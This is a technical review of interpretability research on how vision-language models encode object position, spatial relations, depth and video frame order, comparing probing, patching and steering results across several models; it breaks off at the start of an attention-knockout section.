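The released Qwen3-VL model became much worse at locating objects when the position IDs used in attention no longer distinguished the rows and columns of its image tokens. The largest version tested, with eight billion parameters, fell from 86.1% to 5.3%. Yet a model trained without these IDs drew boxes almost as well as one trained with them, and lost a few points only under the strictest threshold. Qwen3-VL has therefore learned to depend on the IDs, but the retrained models show that another source of position can replace them.

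That source is probably the vision encoder. Qwen3-VL's encoder combines rotary encoding with absolute position embeddings, so its vectors can contain their own coordinates. The causal mask also provides weaker information about position, since each image token can attend only to those before it. Liu and colleagues didn't separate the effects of these two sources. Removing the position IDs between text and image didn't hurt performance and slightly improved the most precise boxes, so text tokens probably don't use those IDs to locate things in the image.

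### Where position becomes readable

Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured how well position can be read from the vectors at each stage of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5. For every layer, they trained one linear probe to predict a token's row and another to predict its column, using 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing.

In both encoders, the probes could recover position from the early layers but hardly at all from the last ones. LLaVA's encoder does start with position information. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) plotted its learned position embeddings in two dimensions and found clearly separate rows and columns. After the connector, the probes in LLaVA reliably identified little more than the four corners of the image.

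Inside the language model, probes could decode position again. Their accuracy rose quickly and peaked at layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-13B and layer 7 in InternVL-3.5-8B. (A caption in the paper's appendix swaps the two LLaVA layers.) Even at the peak, they were most accurate at the corners and edges.

Rotary encoding doesn't store a token's position in its vector, so the layers have to compute it. One possible way is to use the causal mask. If the *n*th token attends equally to itself and every token before it, the first token gets a weight of 1/*n*. The first token's contribution to the result therefore indicates the *n*th token's position.

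Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose that the language model uses the corner tokens as anchors to work out where rows begin and end, much like line breaks in a text. The probes' accuracy fits this idea but doesn't establish it, because the team didn't test whether removing or altering the corner tokens made the other positions unreadable. Neither model strictly needs such anchors. LLaVA's grid is always 24 tokens wide and each InternVL tile is always 16, so the models could have learned those widths in training.

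They also conclude that the language model reconstructs position instead of relying on position information from the encoder. Cui and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral models. They trained linear probes to predict which of three positions in a row or column an object occupied, using vision tokens taken directly after the connector, and the probes were almost always right. When applied to background tokens, the same probes divided the image into strips that matched the positions of the objects.

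The two results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. One probe had to find the exact row or column among as many as 24, while the other needed only a rough position to choose between three places. The teams also studied different models, and the encoders of Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5 mark position differently.

Cui and colleagues also found that the language model can rebuild missing position information. To remove the encoder's position signal, they replaced the tokens of each coloured square with those of the same square shown alone in the centre of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above chance. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 then changed the answer, which it had not reliably done while the encoder's signal was intact. In these models, the encoder seems to be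 the main source of position information, with the language model as a backup. In LLaVA-1.5, where little exact position information survives the encoder, the language model probably reconstructs more of it.

Some researchers doubt that LLaVA uses position much. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) shuffled all of LLaVA-1.5-7B's vision tokens, and its scores on four common tests fell by at most 2.7 points. On CV-Bench 2D, which includes questions about spatial relations, the score fell only from 56.6 to 56.3. They describe the model's input as a "bag of tokens". They think the vision tokens' large norms drown out the position signal, since these range from about 10 to 1,000, while those of text tokens are around 1.

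The same kind of shuffle took LLaVA-7B's score for boxes from 35 to 2, so the model does use the order when a task requires it. The small losses on other tests mostly reflect how little those tests depend on order. The explanation by norms is also incomplete, because LLaVA's language model rescales every vector before computing queries and keys, so a large vector doesn't directly produce large attention scores. Norms could still matter because each layer adds its update to the unscaled vector, and the same update changes a large vector less. Qi and colleagues got better results on a synthetic spatial test by shrinking the vision tokens and adding features from the encoder's middle layers.

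### Which tokens a box depends on

To find out which vision tokens matter for locating an object, Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced some of them with an average vision token just before they entered the language model. This removes the image-specific information in those tokens without leaving a gap in the sequence. The models then repeated the two tasks from the shuffling test, drawing boxes and naming objects. The score for boxes is the average success rate at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

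| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B, boxes | LLaVA-7B, names | InternVL, boxes | InternVL, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Whole object | 5.9 | 19.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Object and one ring of tokens around it | 0.7 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
| Object without its outermost ring | 31.7 | 55.3 | 72.4 | 81.9 |
| A similar number, chosen by gradients | 15.8 | 44.0 | 16.2 | 71.0 |
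| A similar number, chosen at random | 35.1 | 56.6 | 70.5 | 83.0 |

An object covers about 8% of LLaVA's tokens on average. Replacing those tokens nearly eliminated correct bounding boxes, while replacing the same number of random tokens made almost no difference. Replacing tokens chosen by gradients, which estimate each token's influence on the answer, reduced accuracy less than replacing the object's tokens. The pattern was the same on a second photograph collection, Pascal VOC, where LLaVA-7B's score fell from 52.4 to 9.5.

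Some information also spreads beyond the object. Both models did even worse when the surrounding ring of tokens was removed too. With every token on the object removed, InternVL still named a third of the objects, perhaps from traces in neighbouring tokens or from the rest of the scene, such as a kitchen counter that suggests "sink".

Models seem to need the edges of an object more than its middle. When only the tokens inside the object's outermost ring were replaced, InternVL lost about 0.3 points on boxes and LLaVA-7B lost 3.6. The test is limited, though, because small objects have few or no tokens inside the ring to replace.

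### Objects as containers

Schaumlöffel and colleagues call their explanation of these results containerization. In their account, an object's tokens jointly mark out the space it occupies, and the box encloses those tokens. It should therefore hardly matter which part of the object each token shows.

One test of this idea artificially enlarged an object by copying randomly chosen tokens from it into a surrounding ring, one or two tokens wide. For a face, an eye might end up below the mouth. If the model relied on the proper structure of a face, the added tokens should disrupt its prediction or leave the predicted box unchanged. In all three models, the predicted box grew and best matched the true box enlarged by the same amount. This is good evidence that object-like tokens can extend a box even when they are in the wrong place.

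The second test keeps the object's outline and shuffles the tokens inside it. LLaVA-7B's score for boxes stayed at 35.3, and LLaVA-13B's fell only from 47.0 to 45.2. InternVL's fell by almost half, from 72.6 to 37.7, although it named objects as well as before. The order of tokens within an object therefore matters to the strongest of the three models, even though the paper describes the loss from this shuffle as slight compared with shuffling the whole image, which took InternVL to 4.7.

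In the ring results, blanking the inside of an object barely affected InternVL's boxes, so shuffling probably makes them worse by moving the edge tokens. A token from the left edge of a dog may encode that background lies to its left. If shuffling moves that token to the middle of the dog, it marks an edge where there is none. LLaVA seems to treat edge tokens and inner tokens as interchangeable, which would give it a rough outline of the object at best.

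Strict scoring penalizes a rough outline more heavily. The average object covers about 46 of LLaVA's tokens, or roughly 7 by 7. A box that is one column too wide has an IoU of 49/56, or 0.875, and fails the 0.9 threshold. After the shuffle, InternVL scored about as well as LLaVA-7B does normally. InternVL may therefore use a container to find an object's approximate extent and the token order within it to find the exact edges. If so, shuffling should lower the score most at the 0.9 threshold, and reporting each threshold separately would help to test this. Shuffling may also have made InternVL's two views of the same object inconsistent.

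### The overview and the tiles

InternVL receives a small overview of the whole image as well as detailed tiles. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that the overview matters more for drawing precise boxes, even though the tiles show more detail. Replacing the object's tokens in the overview lowered the score for boxes by 36.4 points, while replacing them in the tiles lowered it by 9.7. The score for naming fell by 9.5 and 6.6 points, respectively.

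The overview's advantage may come from its simpler geometry. Its grid and the box coordinates both cover the whole image. To use a token from a tile, the model also needs the tile's position in the image.

The model relied on both views for small objects, where its score for boxes fell by 64.8 points without the overview tokens and by 54.3 points without the tile tokens. For large objects, removing the tile tokens raised the score by 6.5 points, possibly because a large object can stretch across several tiles and its fragments confuse the model more than they help.

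### A few attention heads

The language model has to carry location information from the vision tokens to the answer. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked the text from attending to the object's tokens at different layers. This made LLaVA's bounding boxes least accurate when applied in the early to middle layers, and InternVL's when applied in the middle to late ones. Position is also most readable in those early to middle layers in LLaVA, but in InternVL it is most readable at layer 7, well before the layers where the model most uses the object's tokens.

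They then used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible. For each of 50 photographs, they ran the model on the original and on a copy edited to remove the object. They copied the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much of the lost probability of the correct answer this restored. Most heads restored almost none of it. The few that mattered were mainly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL.

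Drawing boxes around objects and naming them depend on mostly different attention heads. Of the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks shared two in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Switching off the heads most important for drawing boxes damaged localisation far more than switching off the same number of unimportant heads. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025), an independent study, reports that the attention maps of only three heads are enough to locate a described object.

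Switching off the attention heads used for naming objects also made the model's bounding boxes less accurate. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer from this that the model first identifies an object and then locates it. That order makes sense, since a model can't draw a box around a dog without finding out which tokens show it. But the patching experiment compared images with and without the object, not images with the object in different places. A head that only signals the presence of a dog could therefore score highly on both tasks. Moving the dog from one side of the image to the other would show more directly which heads carry its position.

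## How models represent left, right, above and behind

To draw a box around an object, a model only has to find that object. To answer "What colour is the square to the left of the green one?", it has to find two squares, compare their positions and report the colour of one of them. It can register every colour and position and still fail if it loses track of which colour is at which position.

Cognitive scientists use *binding* to mean linking an object to its properties and location. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle, so a model that stored only a list of these features couldn't tell the two pictures apart.

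### Position as a label

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B binds features. They showed it several coloured shapes with a caption describing all but one, and it had to describe the remaining shape. In layers 19 and 20, the final token's activations grouped by the position of the missing object, whatever the object was. From layer 23 on, they grouped by its colour and shape. The model seems to find the missing object's position first and then retrieve its colour and shape.

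Activation patching supports this order. In a version with two objects, the caption named object A, so the correct continuation was object B. The researchers took a run in which A and B had swapped places and copied the output of single attention heads into the original run. Some heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, pushed the answer towards the colour of A. These heads carried B's position in the swapped picture, which A occupied in the original. They can't have carried B's colour, because B was the missing object in both runs and the answer would not have moved towards A. Heads in layers 21 to 27 carried the colour itself.

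Assouel and colleagues call these content-independent markers position IDs. M-RoPE's row and column numbers are also called position IDs, so "position symbols" is clearer here. A position symbol identifies a place without describing what is in it, much like a variable in a computer program.

In another test, the team changed the keys of the vision tokens, which determine where attention goes. For two positions A and B, they averaged the difference between the keys over many images:

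$$D_{A \to B} = \mathbb{E}[k_B - k_A]$$

They added this vector to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B. If the model looks up objects by position, it should then find B's colour when asked about A. It did so in 93% to 99% of cases when the change covered layers 21 to 28. Because the vector is an average over many images, it describes no particular object, so this is good evidence that the symbols are independent of content. The evidence comes from one model and simple shapes on a grid.

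Weak position symbols also explain some binding errors. On a 4 by 4 grid, the model described the missing object correctly in 79% of cases when the objects had distinct features, but in only 59% when many shared a colour or shape. Replacing the final token's activation at layer 18 with an average for the same position, taken from the pictures with distinct objects, raised the lower figure to 70%. Since the substitute already encoded the correct position, the remaining errors must have another cause, perhaps the later retrieval of the features.

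### Spatial IDs on object words

Kang and colleagues found position markers in the words of the question. In their mirror-swap experiment, the model answered a question about left and right in a photograph while they patched in activations from a run on the photograph's mirror image. They tried this with all vision tokens, all text tokens, and only the words that name the objects.

Swapping the vision tokens in early layers changed the answer, as did swapping the text tokens in later layers. Swapping the object words alone changed it only in a narrow band of middle layers. Information about where a dog is, for example, therefore seems to move from the image to the word "dog", then to the rest of the text.

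In a related test, the objects stayed in place but exchanged colours. In the example the paper presents, swapping the activations of the word "backpack" had no effect, because the backpack hadn't moved. Swapping the activations of the colour words did change the answer. The word "red" apparently encodes where red appears, and the model matches that place to the backpack's. If so, the model is again binding by position, here in the words of the question.

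To isolate the position marker, Kang and colleagues placed rendered objects in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid, on top of random backgrounds. Let *φ*(*o*; *i*, *j*) be the activation of the word for object *o* when the object is in cell (*i*, *j*). The spatial ID of that cell is

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\phi(o;i,j) - \bar\phi(o)\right]$$

where *φ̄*(*o*) is the object's average over all 16 cells and *N* is the number of objects. Take the word "dog". Its average over the cells keeps what the activations have in common, such as the meaning of the word, while the effects of the different positions largely cancel. Subtracting that average leaves mainly the effect of this cell. Averaging over objects then removes whatever is peculiar to dogs.

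The resulting IDs form an approximate grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction. The IDs looked similar when the question was only whether the object was in the picture, so the model appears to attach a position to the word even when the question isn't about position.

### Where the IDs could come from

Kang and colleagues also derive how such IDs could arise. Suppose each vision token is a sum of content and position,

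$$x_p = s_p + P\,\psi(p) + \varepsilon_p$$

where *s* encodes the content of patch *p*, *ψ*(*p*) is its position encoding, *P* is a fixed matrix and *ε* is a small remainder. If the word "dog" attends only to the patch that shows the dog, attention adds *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵥ*x*ₚ to the word's activation, where the two matrices are fixed parts of the attention head. The dog's content is the same wherever it stands, so it drops out when the average over positions is subtracted:

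$$\Delta(p) \approx W_{out} W_V P\left(\psi(p) - \bar\psi\right)$$

The spatial ID is then a linear transformation of the position encoding, and the same one for every object.

The paper calls the assumptions behind this very weak, but the first is stronger than that. It requires the encoder's position signal to remain a separate, additive part of each vision token, and other researchers dispute that it does. Encoders with rotary encoding don't add a position vector.

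To check the derivation, the team fitted a linear map from position encodings to spatial IDs in three models. The map explained 85% to 90% of the variance with three dimensions and 46% to 61% with two. However, they measured the fit on the same 16 positions, in a 4 by 4 grid, that they used to find the map, so many smooth grid-like patterns might fit about as well. The result is compatible with the derivation but doesn't show that the IDs come from the encoder.

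### Changing answers with spatial IDs

The evidence that models use the IDs is better. To reverse an answer, Kang and colleagues added the ID of one position to an object word and subtracted the ID of the mirrored position. In this steering test on 11 models, adding and subtracting the IDs flipped a median of about 64% of answers (the paper prints both 64.4% and 64.6%), while noise flipped 29.5%. They report results from the three layers where steering worked best and use the same layers for the noise, so the comparison somewhat favours the IDs.

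Two controls support the result. In LLaVA, horizontal IDs didn't change answers about above and below, and vertical IDs didn't change answers about left and right. In LLaVA-13B, adding IDs to the object words flipped 48% of answers, but adding the same IDs to words such as "left" and "right" flipped only 15%. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 72% and 48%, so the information is less concentrated in the object words there.

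When LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-VL-11B answered a question incorrectly, the IDs on the two object words more often pointed to the wrong order. Inserting correct IDs at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy on synthetic images by 13.4%. Inserting them at a later layer in Llama raised its accuracy by only about 1%, but Llama had made fewer mistakes to begin with.

### Order in the background

Kelly Cui and colleagues traced position to the vision tokens. In their basic test, the model sees a row of three coloured squares, for example red, green and blue, and has to name the colour to the left of the green one. A second image swaps the red and blue squares. The researchers replaced the red square's vision tokens in the first image with the red square's tokens from the second, where it was on the right, and did the same for blue. Each place kept its colour, but its tokens now came from the opposite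 side of the second image.

If the squares' own tokens determined the order, exchanging them should have changed the answer from red to blue. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it didn't do so reliably at any layer. The answer flipped when the researchers also exchanged the background tokens above and below each square, either as the vision tokens entered the language model or at any layer up to about the 23rd.

The two conditions differ a lot in size. Qwen2-VL represents these images as a 12 by 12 grid of tokens. The two squares cover eight tokens, while two strips four columns wide cover about two thirds of the grid. The experiment therefore shows that the squares' tokens are not enough, but it doesn't show which background tokens matter.

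Linear probes suggest how the strips arise. In Gemma 3, whose SigLIP encoder adds a learned position embedding to each patch, a probe trained on the squares also recognised the position of background patches in the same column before the first attention layer. In Qwen2-VL, whose encoder uses only rotary encoding, the probe started at chance and reached 91% after five layers and 100% after ten. Patches in one column share a coordinate, so it makes sense that they have similar position information, whether the encoder adds it directly or builds it through attention.

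The team also tested whether the encoder represents absolute position ("in the middle of the image") or order ("the first of three"). They shifted the row of squares so that the same spot held the last square in one layout and the first in the other. A probe trained on both layouts distinguished these cases, so the tokens contain information about order. A probe trained on one layout did badly on the other, which suggests that the tokens also encode absolute position. When the team swapped strips between the layouts, some answers matched order and others matched absolute position.

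### A second source in the language model

After Kelly Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position signal, the language model partly compensated by rebuilding order in its middle layers. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to between 43% and 62%, depending on the type of object, but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. The rebuilt signal encoded almost nothing but order and probably comes from the sequence of tokens.

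This account of a main source and a backup doesn't fit every model equally well:

- In Qwen3-VL-8B, exchanging strips had no effect at the input but flipped the answer from layer 1 on. The encoder can still be the source, because this model's first layers also receive encoder features.
- In Pixtral-12B, the strips had an effect only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which the language model rebuilt the order after the signal had been removed. Here the language model seems to do most of the work itself. Removing the encoder's signal even coincided with higher accuracy on one task (78% instead of 55%).
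- Qwen2-VL-2B fell to 19% on images of everyday objects, well below the level of guessing, so it had no working backup for that task.

### The test on photographs

To find out whether the encoder's signal matters in ordinary photographs, the team tested the models on 440 items from COCO-spatial. An item counted as correct only if the model answered correctly with the two options in both orders. The team then added the directions from their position probes to all vision tokens. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions.

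These are upper limits, because the researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each item and kept whichever value gave the best outcome. With a single strength for all items, the order directions corrected 42.6% of Qwen's failures and 26.8% of Gemma's. In a stricter check, they chose the strength on about 70% of the failures and tested it on the rest:

| Model and relation | Corrected by order directions | Corrected by random directions |
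|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, left or right | 10 of 31 | 5 of 31 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, above or below | 8 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Gemma-3-4B, left or right | 9 of 41 | 7 of 41 |
| Gemma-3-4B, above or below | 6 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Overall, the order directions corrected about twice as many held-out failures as random directions did. This advantage is much smaller than the headline figures suggest, and for Gemma on left and right it is two items. The advantage was clearer on composites of staged photographs from the What'sUp test, where the order directions corrected 78 of Gemma's 134 failures and random directions corrected 17.

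The change can also make correct answers wrong. Applying one strength to all 440 items raised Qwen's accuracy from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma's only from 52.7% to 53.6%.

It isn't clear why the method works, because the paper's formula adds the same vectors to every vision token, which by itself doesn't mark one object as further left than another. The added vectors may make later layers respond more strongly to position information that is already there. A direction learned from left and right also corrected 33% of failures on above and below, nearly as many as a direction learned from above and below (35%). The model may be amplifying something closer to "first" and "second" than to "left" and "right".

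### Two routes to the answer

Kang and colleagues found the decisive information on the words of the question, whereas in Kelly Cui's experiments the final token seems to retrieve a colour directly from the image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these results differ because the route visual information takes depends on the task.

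One experiment ran Qwen3-VL-4B on pairs of images with different answers and replaced the activations of all text tokens, in every layer, with those from the other image. The text tokens and the vision tokens then carried conflicting information. On questions about spatial relations, the model's answer matched the text tokens for 98% of synthetic images and 91% of photographs. When the model had to name an object, its answer matched the text tokens for 0% of synthetic images and 3% of photographs. When it had to locate a single object, it relied on vision tokens for simple shapes, but on text tokens for 90% of photographs.

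By this account, "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" is a question about a relation, which the model answers by comparing two positions it has attached to words. Salazar and colleagues classify the question about the colour of a square as recognition because the colour is a property the model can look up in the image. This classification is plausible, but their recognition task with synthetic images showed a single shape, so they didn't test a question that combines a relation with a colour.

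They also found a reason to be cautious about experiments that remove information. When they blocked the final token from attending to the image, the model still named objects correctly by switching to the route through the text, although patching had shown that it normally uses the blocked route. The order that Kelly Cui and colleagues found in the middle layers after removing the encoder's signal may be a similar fallback. Their result shows that the language model can rebuild order, but not how much it does so when the signal is intact.

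### Encoder or language model?

Kelly Cui and colleagues think the encoder is the main source of position information, while Schaumlöffel and colleagues think the language model reconstructs it. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Enhao Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed only the position codes, not the pixels, and reached a result close to Kelly Cui and colleagues'.

| | Schaumlöffel and colleagues | Kelly Cui and colleagues | Enhao Cui and colleagues |
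|---|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Exact row and column of each token | Which of three places an object occupies | Whether the answer matches that for a flipped image |
| Encoders | CLIP, InternViT | Those of Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 (SigLIP) and Pixtral | Those of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 |
| What they changed about position | Order of the tokens after the connector | Strips of tokens exchanged or stripped of order | Position codes mirrored in the encoder or the language model |
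| Main task | Boxes around objects | Colour or name of a neighbouring object | Left or right |

In Enhao Cui's main experiment, a patch in column *w* of a grid *W* columns wide received the position code of column

$$w' = W - 1 - w$$

inside the encoder. The content of the patch and its place in the language model's input stayed the same. If the model takes left and right from the encoder's position code, it should answer as if someone had flipped the image. It did so on 84.3% to 93.2% of left–right questions in the main models of the three series. Mirroring the width numbers in the language model instead changed at most 2.8% of answers, among questions that the model got right for both the original and the flipped image. Reversing the order of the tokens had no more effect than a control along the other axis.

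Because there are only two possible answers, general disruption can also flip an answer. Random rearrangements of the encoder's columns flipped many answers even when they kept the two objects in order, but the share flipped was 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points higher when they reversed that order. The answer therefore depends on the objects' order as well as on general disruption. Shifting the columns by half the grid flipped most answers, but it also swaps the two halves of the image and so reverses many pairs of objects. The test on the language model's side is weak in Qwen2.5-VL because the width numbers there control slowly rotating pairs, so mirroring them changes little. The test of token order doesn't have this problem.

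These results remove much of the apparent conflict. InternVL3 belongs to the same series as InternVL-3.5, in which probes could hardly recover a token's row or column at the end of the encoder, but mirroring the encoder's positions in InternVL3-2B still flipped most left–right answers. A model can lose the exact column of a patch and still keep enough information to tell which of two objects is further left. In Gemma 3, a probe's accuracy on the three-way order of the squares fell only from 99.6% in the middle of the encoder to 94.7% near its end.

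The results also depend on the task. Shuffling the vision tokens after the connector left the contents of each vector unchanged, but it ruined the bounding boxes of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5. It hardly changed LLaVA's score on CV-Bench. Removing the row and column numbers between image tokens ruined Qwen3-VL's boxes, but mirroring its width numbers barely affected how it told left from right. Most likely, the encoder supplies coarse spatial relations, and current models also need the language model's own position signals for precise boxes.

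Nobody has yet tested this directly in one model. Applying Enhao Cui's mirrors to LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 while they draw boxes would decide it. Suppose a photograph shows a dog near the left edge, and the position codes are mirrored in the encoder only. If the box moves to the right edge, the encoder supplied the location, and if it stays on the left, the language model did. Reversing the tokens within each row, with the encoder intact, should have the opposite result. A box is more informative than the word "left" because a confused model is unlikely to produce the mirrored coordinates by chance.

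Probes can recover position from the models' middle layers, but a further test would be needed to show that the models use it. Researchers could take two images with a dog in different places, remove the encoder's position signal from both, and copy the middle-layer vision tokens from one image to the other. They could then check whether the model's bounding box moves to where the dog stands in the image the tokens came from.

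### From above to behind

Vertical relations are less clear-cut than horizontal ones. In Gemma 3, exchanging strips at the encoder's output didn't change the answer when the squares were in a column. Enhao Cui and colleagues cite a study of 14 models in which every capable model took left and right from the image but relied largely on expectations for above and below. A lamp is more often on a table than under it, but no similar expectation favours left over right. A few patches can also show whether an object is on or under another, since an object resting on a table touches and partly covers it.

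Depth is even harder, because an image has no axis for it. Kang and colleagues suggest that models have to answer questions about depth with their two-dimensional spatial IDs. When the researchers steered LLaVA-1.5-7B with IDs that differed only in vertical position, its answers about "front" and "behind" changed along with those about "above" and "below".

The paper contradicts itself on which words go together. In the steering experiment, the IDs that favoured "above" also favoured "front". In a second analysis, which projects the words onto the grid of IDs, the text pairs "above" with "behind", but the figure caption pairs it with "front". The experiment covers only one older model. It shows that height and depth share a direction in that model, but not whether "above" goes with "front" or "behind".

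*Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might learn to connect height in an image with distance. On level ground, more distant objects usually appear higher in a photograph. Of the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench, 80.9% follow this pattern and only 10.7% contradict it, so a model can score well by judging height instead of distance. The table shows accuracy on both kinds of question.

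| Model | Follows the rule (%) | Contradicts the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 |
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 |
| RoboRefer-2B, trained on spatial data | 87.0 | 59.7 |

Photographs contain other clues to depth, such as size and overlap, so the team also rendered scenes inside a tunnel, where objects at the same distance from the camera can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling and height doesn't predict depth. Qwen2.5-VL-3B assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.78 when the farther object was higher, but 0.36 when it was lower.

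Min and colleagues found the same connection inside the models. They compared activations for pairs of examples that differed only in the relation between two objects. Left and right formed stable, opposite directions, while the directions for height and depth often overlapped. Models with better-separated directions were more robust when the usual rule failed. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the steering results.

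They write that the bias grows with more spatial training data, but their own figures are mixed. After training on two million examples, the gap on EmbSpatial-Bench widened from 22 to 37 points for Qwen2.5-VL but narrowed slightly for the other two models. On CV-Bench, it shrank from 34 points to 3 for one of those two, NVILA-Lite-2B. More training data can evidently weaken the shortcut, but it doesn't do so reliably.

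Part of the shortcut may start in the encoder. Enhao Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's tendency to treat higher objects as farther away depended on intact row positions in the encoder. Randomly rearranging the rows also weakened this tendency. The effect was smaller in the 3B model and didn't appear on EmbSpatial-Bench.

A model can also have depth information that it doesn't use. Enhao Cui and colleagues cite work in which the model's answer followed a misleading clue even though probes could read the correct depth order from the objects' vision tokens. Writing the decoded direction back into those tokens shifted the answers.

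Kelly Cui's team tried a similar change in Qwen2-VL-2B, using What'sUp photographs with one object in front of or behind another. Adding the directions from their probes corrected 14 of 20 held-out failures, compared with 6 for random directions. But an object placed in front of another on a table usually appears lower in the picture, so those directions may encode height instead of depth. Tests on tunnel scenes, where nearer objects don't always appear lower, would show which they encode.

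## How order and motion are represented in video

Unlike depth in an image, time has its own axis in a video, because the frames come in order. A multimodal model can use that order only if enough frames reach its language model and something marks which came first.

### What frame sampling leaves out

Multimodal models usually receive only a sample of a video's frames. *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open models at two frames per second, with at most 64 frames per clip. In an hour-long video, 64 evenly spaced frames are nearly a minute apart.

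Suppose a wheel with one red spoke turns clockwise at one and a half turns per second. At two frames per second, it makes three quarters of a turn between frames, so in each new frame the spoke is a quarter turn anticlockwise from its last position. A wheel that turns anticlockwise at half a turn per second produces exactly the same frames. In general, if a model samples one frame every Δ seconds, a wheel turning at *f* turns per second looks the same as one turning at *f* + *k*/Δ, for any positive or negative whole number *k*. By frame *n*, the second wheel has made

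$$\left(f + \frac{k}{\Delta}\right)n\Delta = fn\Delta + kn$$

turns. The difference of *kn* is a whole number of turns, which doesn't show in a picture.

No later stage can recover this wheel's direction or speed unless the frames contain another clue, such as motion blur. Four frames per second would be enough to tell these two wheels apart. Luan and colleagues used that rate for one set of rendered clips to reduce this kind of error, known as aliasing.

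### From frames to vectors

Some models also merge neighbouring frames. According to *TimeLens* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL merges every two consecutive frames when it turns patches into vectors. As with the connector's two-by-two merger, the merged vector preserves order only if the model applies different filters to each input. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL's filters for the two frames are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. The merged vector is therefore close to a blend of both frames and contains little information about which came first.

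After this step, most vision encoders process each frame, or each merged pair of frames, separately. A video encoder lets patches attend to patches in other frames. Meta's V-JEPA, for example, learns without captions by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. V-JEPA 2 followed in 2025, and VL-JEPA extends the approach to language.

*Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types of encoder by training probes to tell whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. The test clips showed irreversible events, and people got 89.2% of them right. Probes on two sizes of the original V-JEPA scored 85.0% and 88.8%. InternVideo2, another video encoder, scored 81.1% before it was aligned with captions and 49.5% afterwards. DINOv2 and the encoders of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL scored between 49.5% and 50.7%, no better than guessing.

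For the frame-by-frame encoders, this result largely follows from the design of the probe. Like a resampler, the probe computes a weighted sum that ignores the order of the vectors, and a clip and its reverse contain the same frames. The vectors themselves don't encode order, but the language model receives them in sequence. When the *REVEAL* study's probe kept the frames in order, it reached 73.1% on the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, whose language models receive the frames in order, stayed at chance even after Han and colleagues trained the connectors and language models on the task.

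The connector can also lose information that the video encoder captured. Han and colleagues connected the first version of InternVideo2 to a language model in several ways. With a Q-Former, the model stayed close to chance. An MLP did much better, especially when it kept all the time steps. On this task, reducing spatial detail hurt accuracy less than dropping time steps. With 256 vision tokens, a model that kept 16 time steps and shrank each grid to 4 by 4 scored 92.0%, while one with 4 time steps and 8 by 8 grids scored 78.8%. With 1,024 tokens, the scores were closer, at 95.1% and 91.8%.

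### Position IDs and written timestamps

*VidToC* (2026) describes using either position encoding or timestamps inserted as text to tell the language model when a frame occurred. Timestamps have the advantage of staying the same when a model discards some tokens and renumbers the rest.

Qwen2.5-VL bases its time IDs on elapsed time, so a longer gap between frames produces a larger jump in the IDs. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives two reasons for dropping this method: the IDs become very large and sparse in long videos, and the model needs training videos at many different frame rates to learn what the jumps mean. Qwen3-VL instead puts text such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames. During training, the timestamps appear both in seconds and in hours, minutes and seconds.

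### Order from the causal mask

A model might not need either kind of marker, because the causal mask already makes order matter by letting tokens attend to earlier frames but not later ones. If a door is closed in the first frame and open in the last, the last frame's tokens can combine "open now" with "closed before". If the frames are reversed, the last frame's tokens can instead combine "closed now" with "open before", which describes a door closing.

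Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, argue that this is the main source of order in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. When they reversed the time IDs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but left the frames in place, the probability of the right answer fell by only 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the question format. When they reversed the frames but kept each frame's original ID, it fell by up to 15.5 points.

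Removing the position encoding from a single layer made almost no difference except in the first layer, where the probability fell by up to 60 points. That drop came from the text, since shuffling the question's position IDs in the first layer lowered the probability by up to 53 points, while shuffling the video's IDs changed almost nothing.

They then used attention knockout, blocking five layers at a time, to find the route from the frames to the answer:

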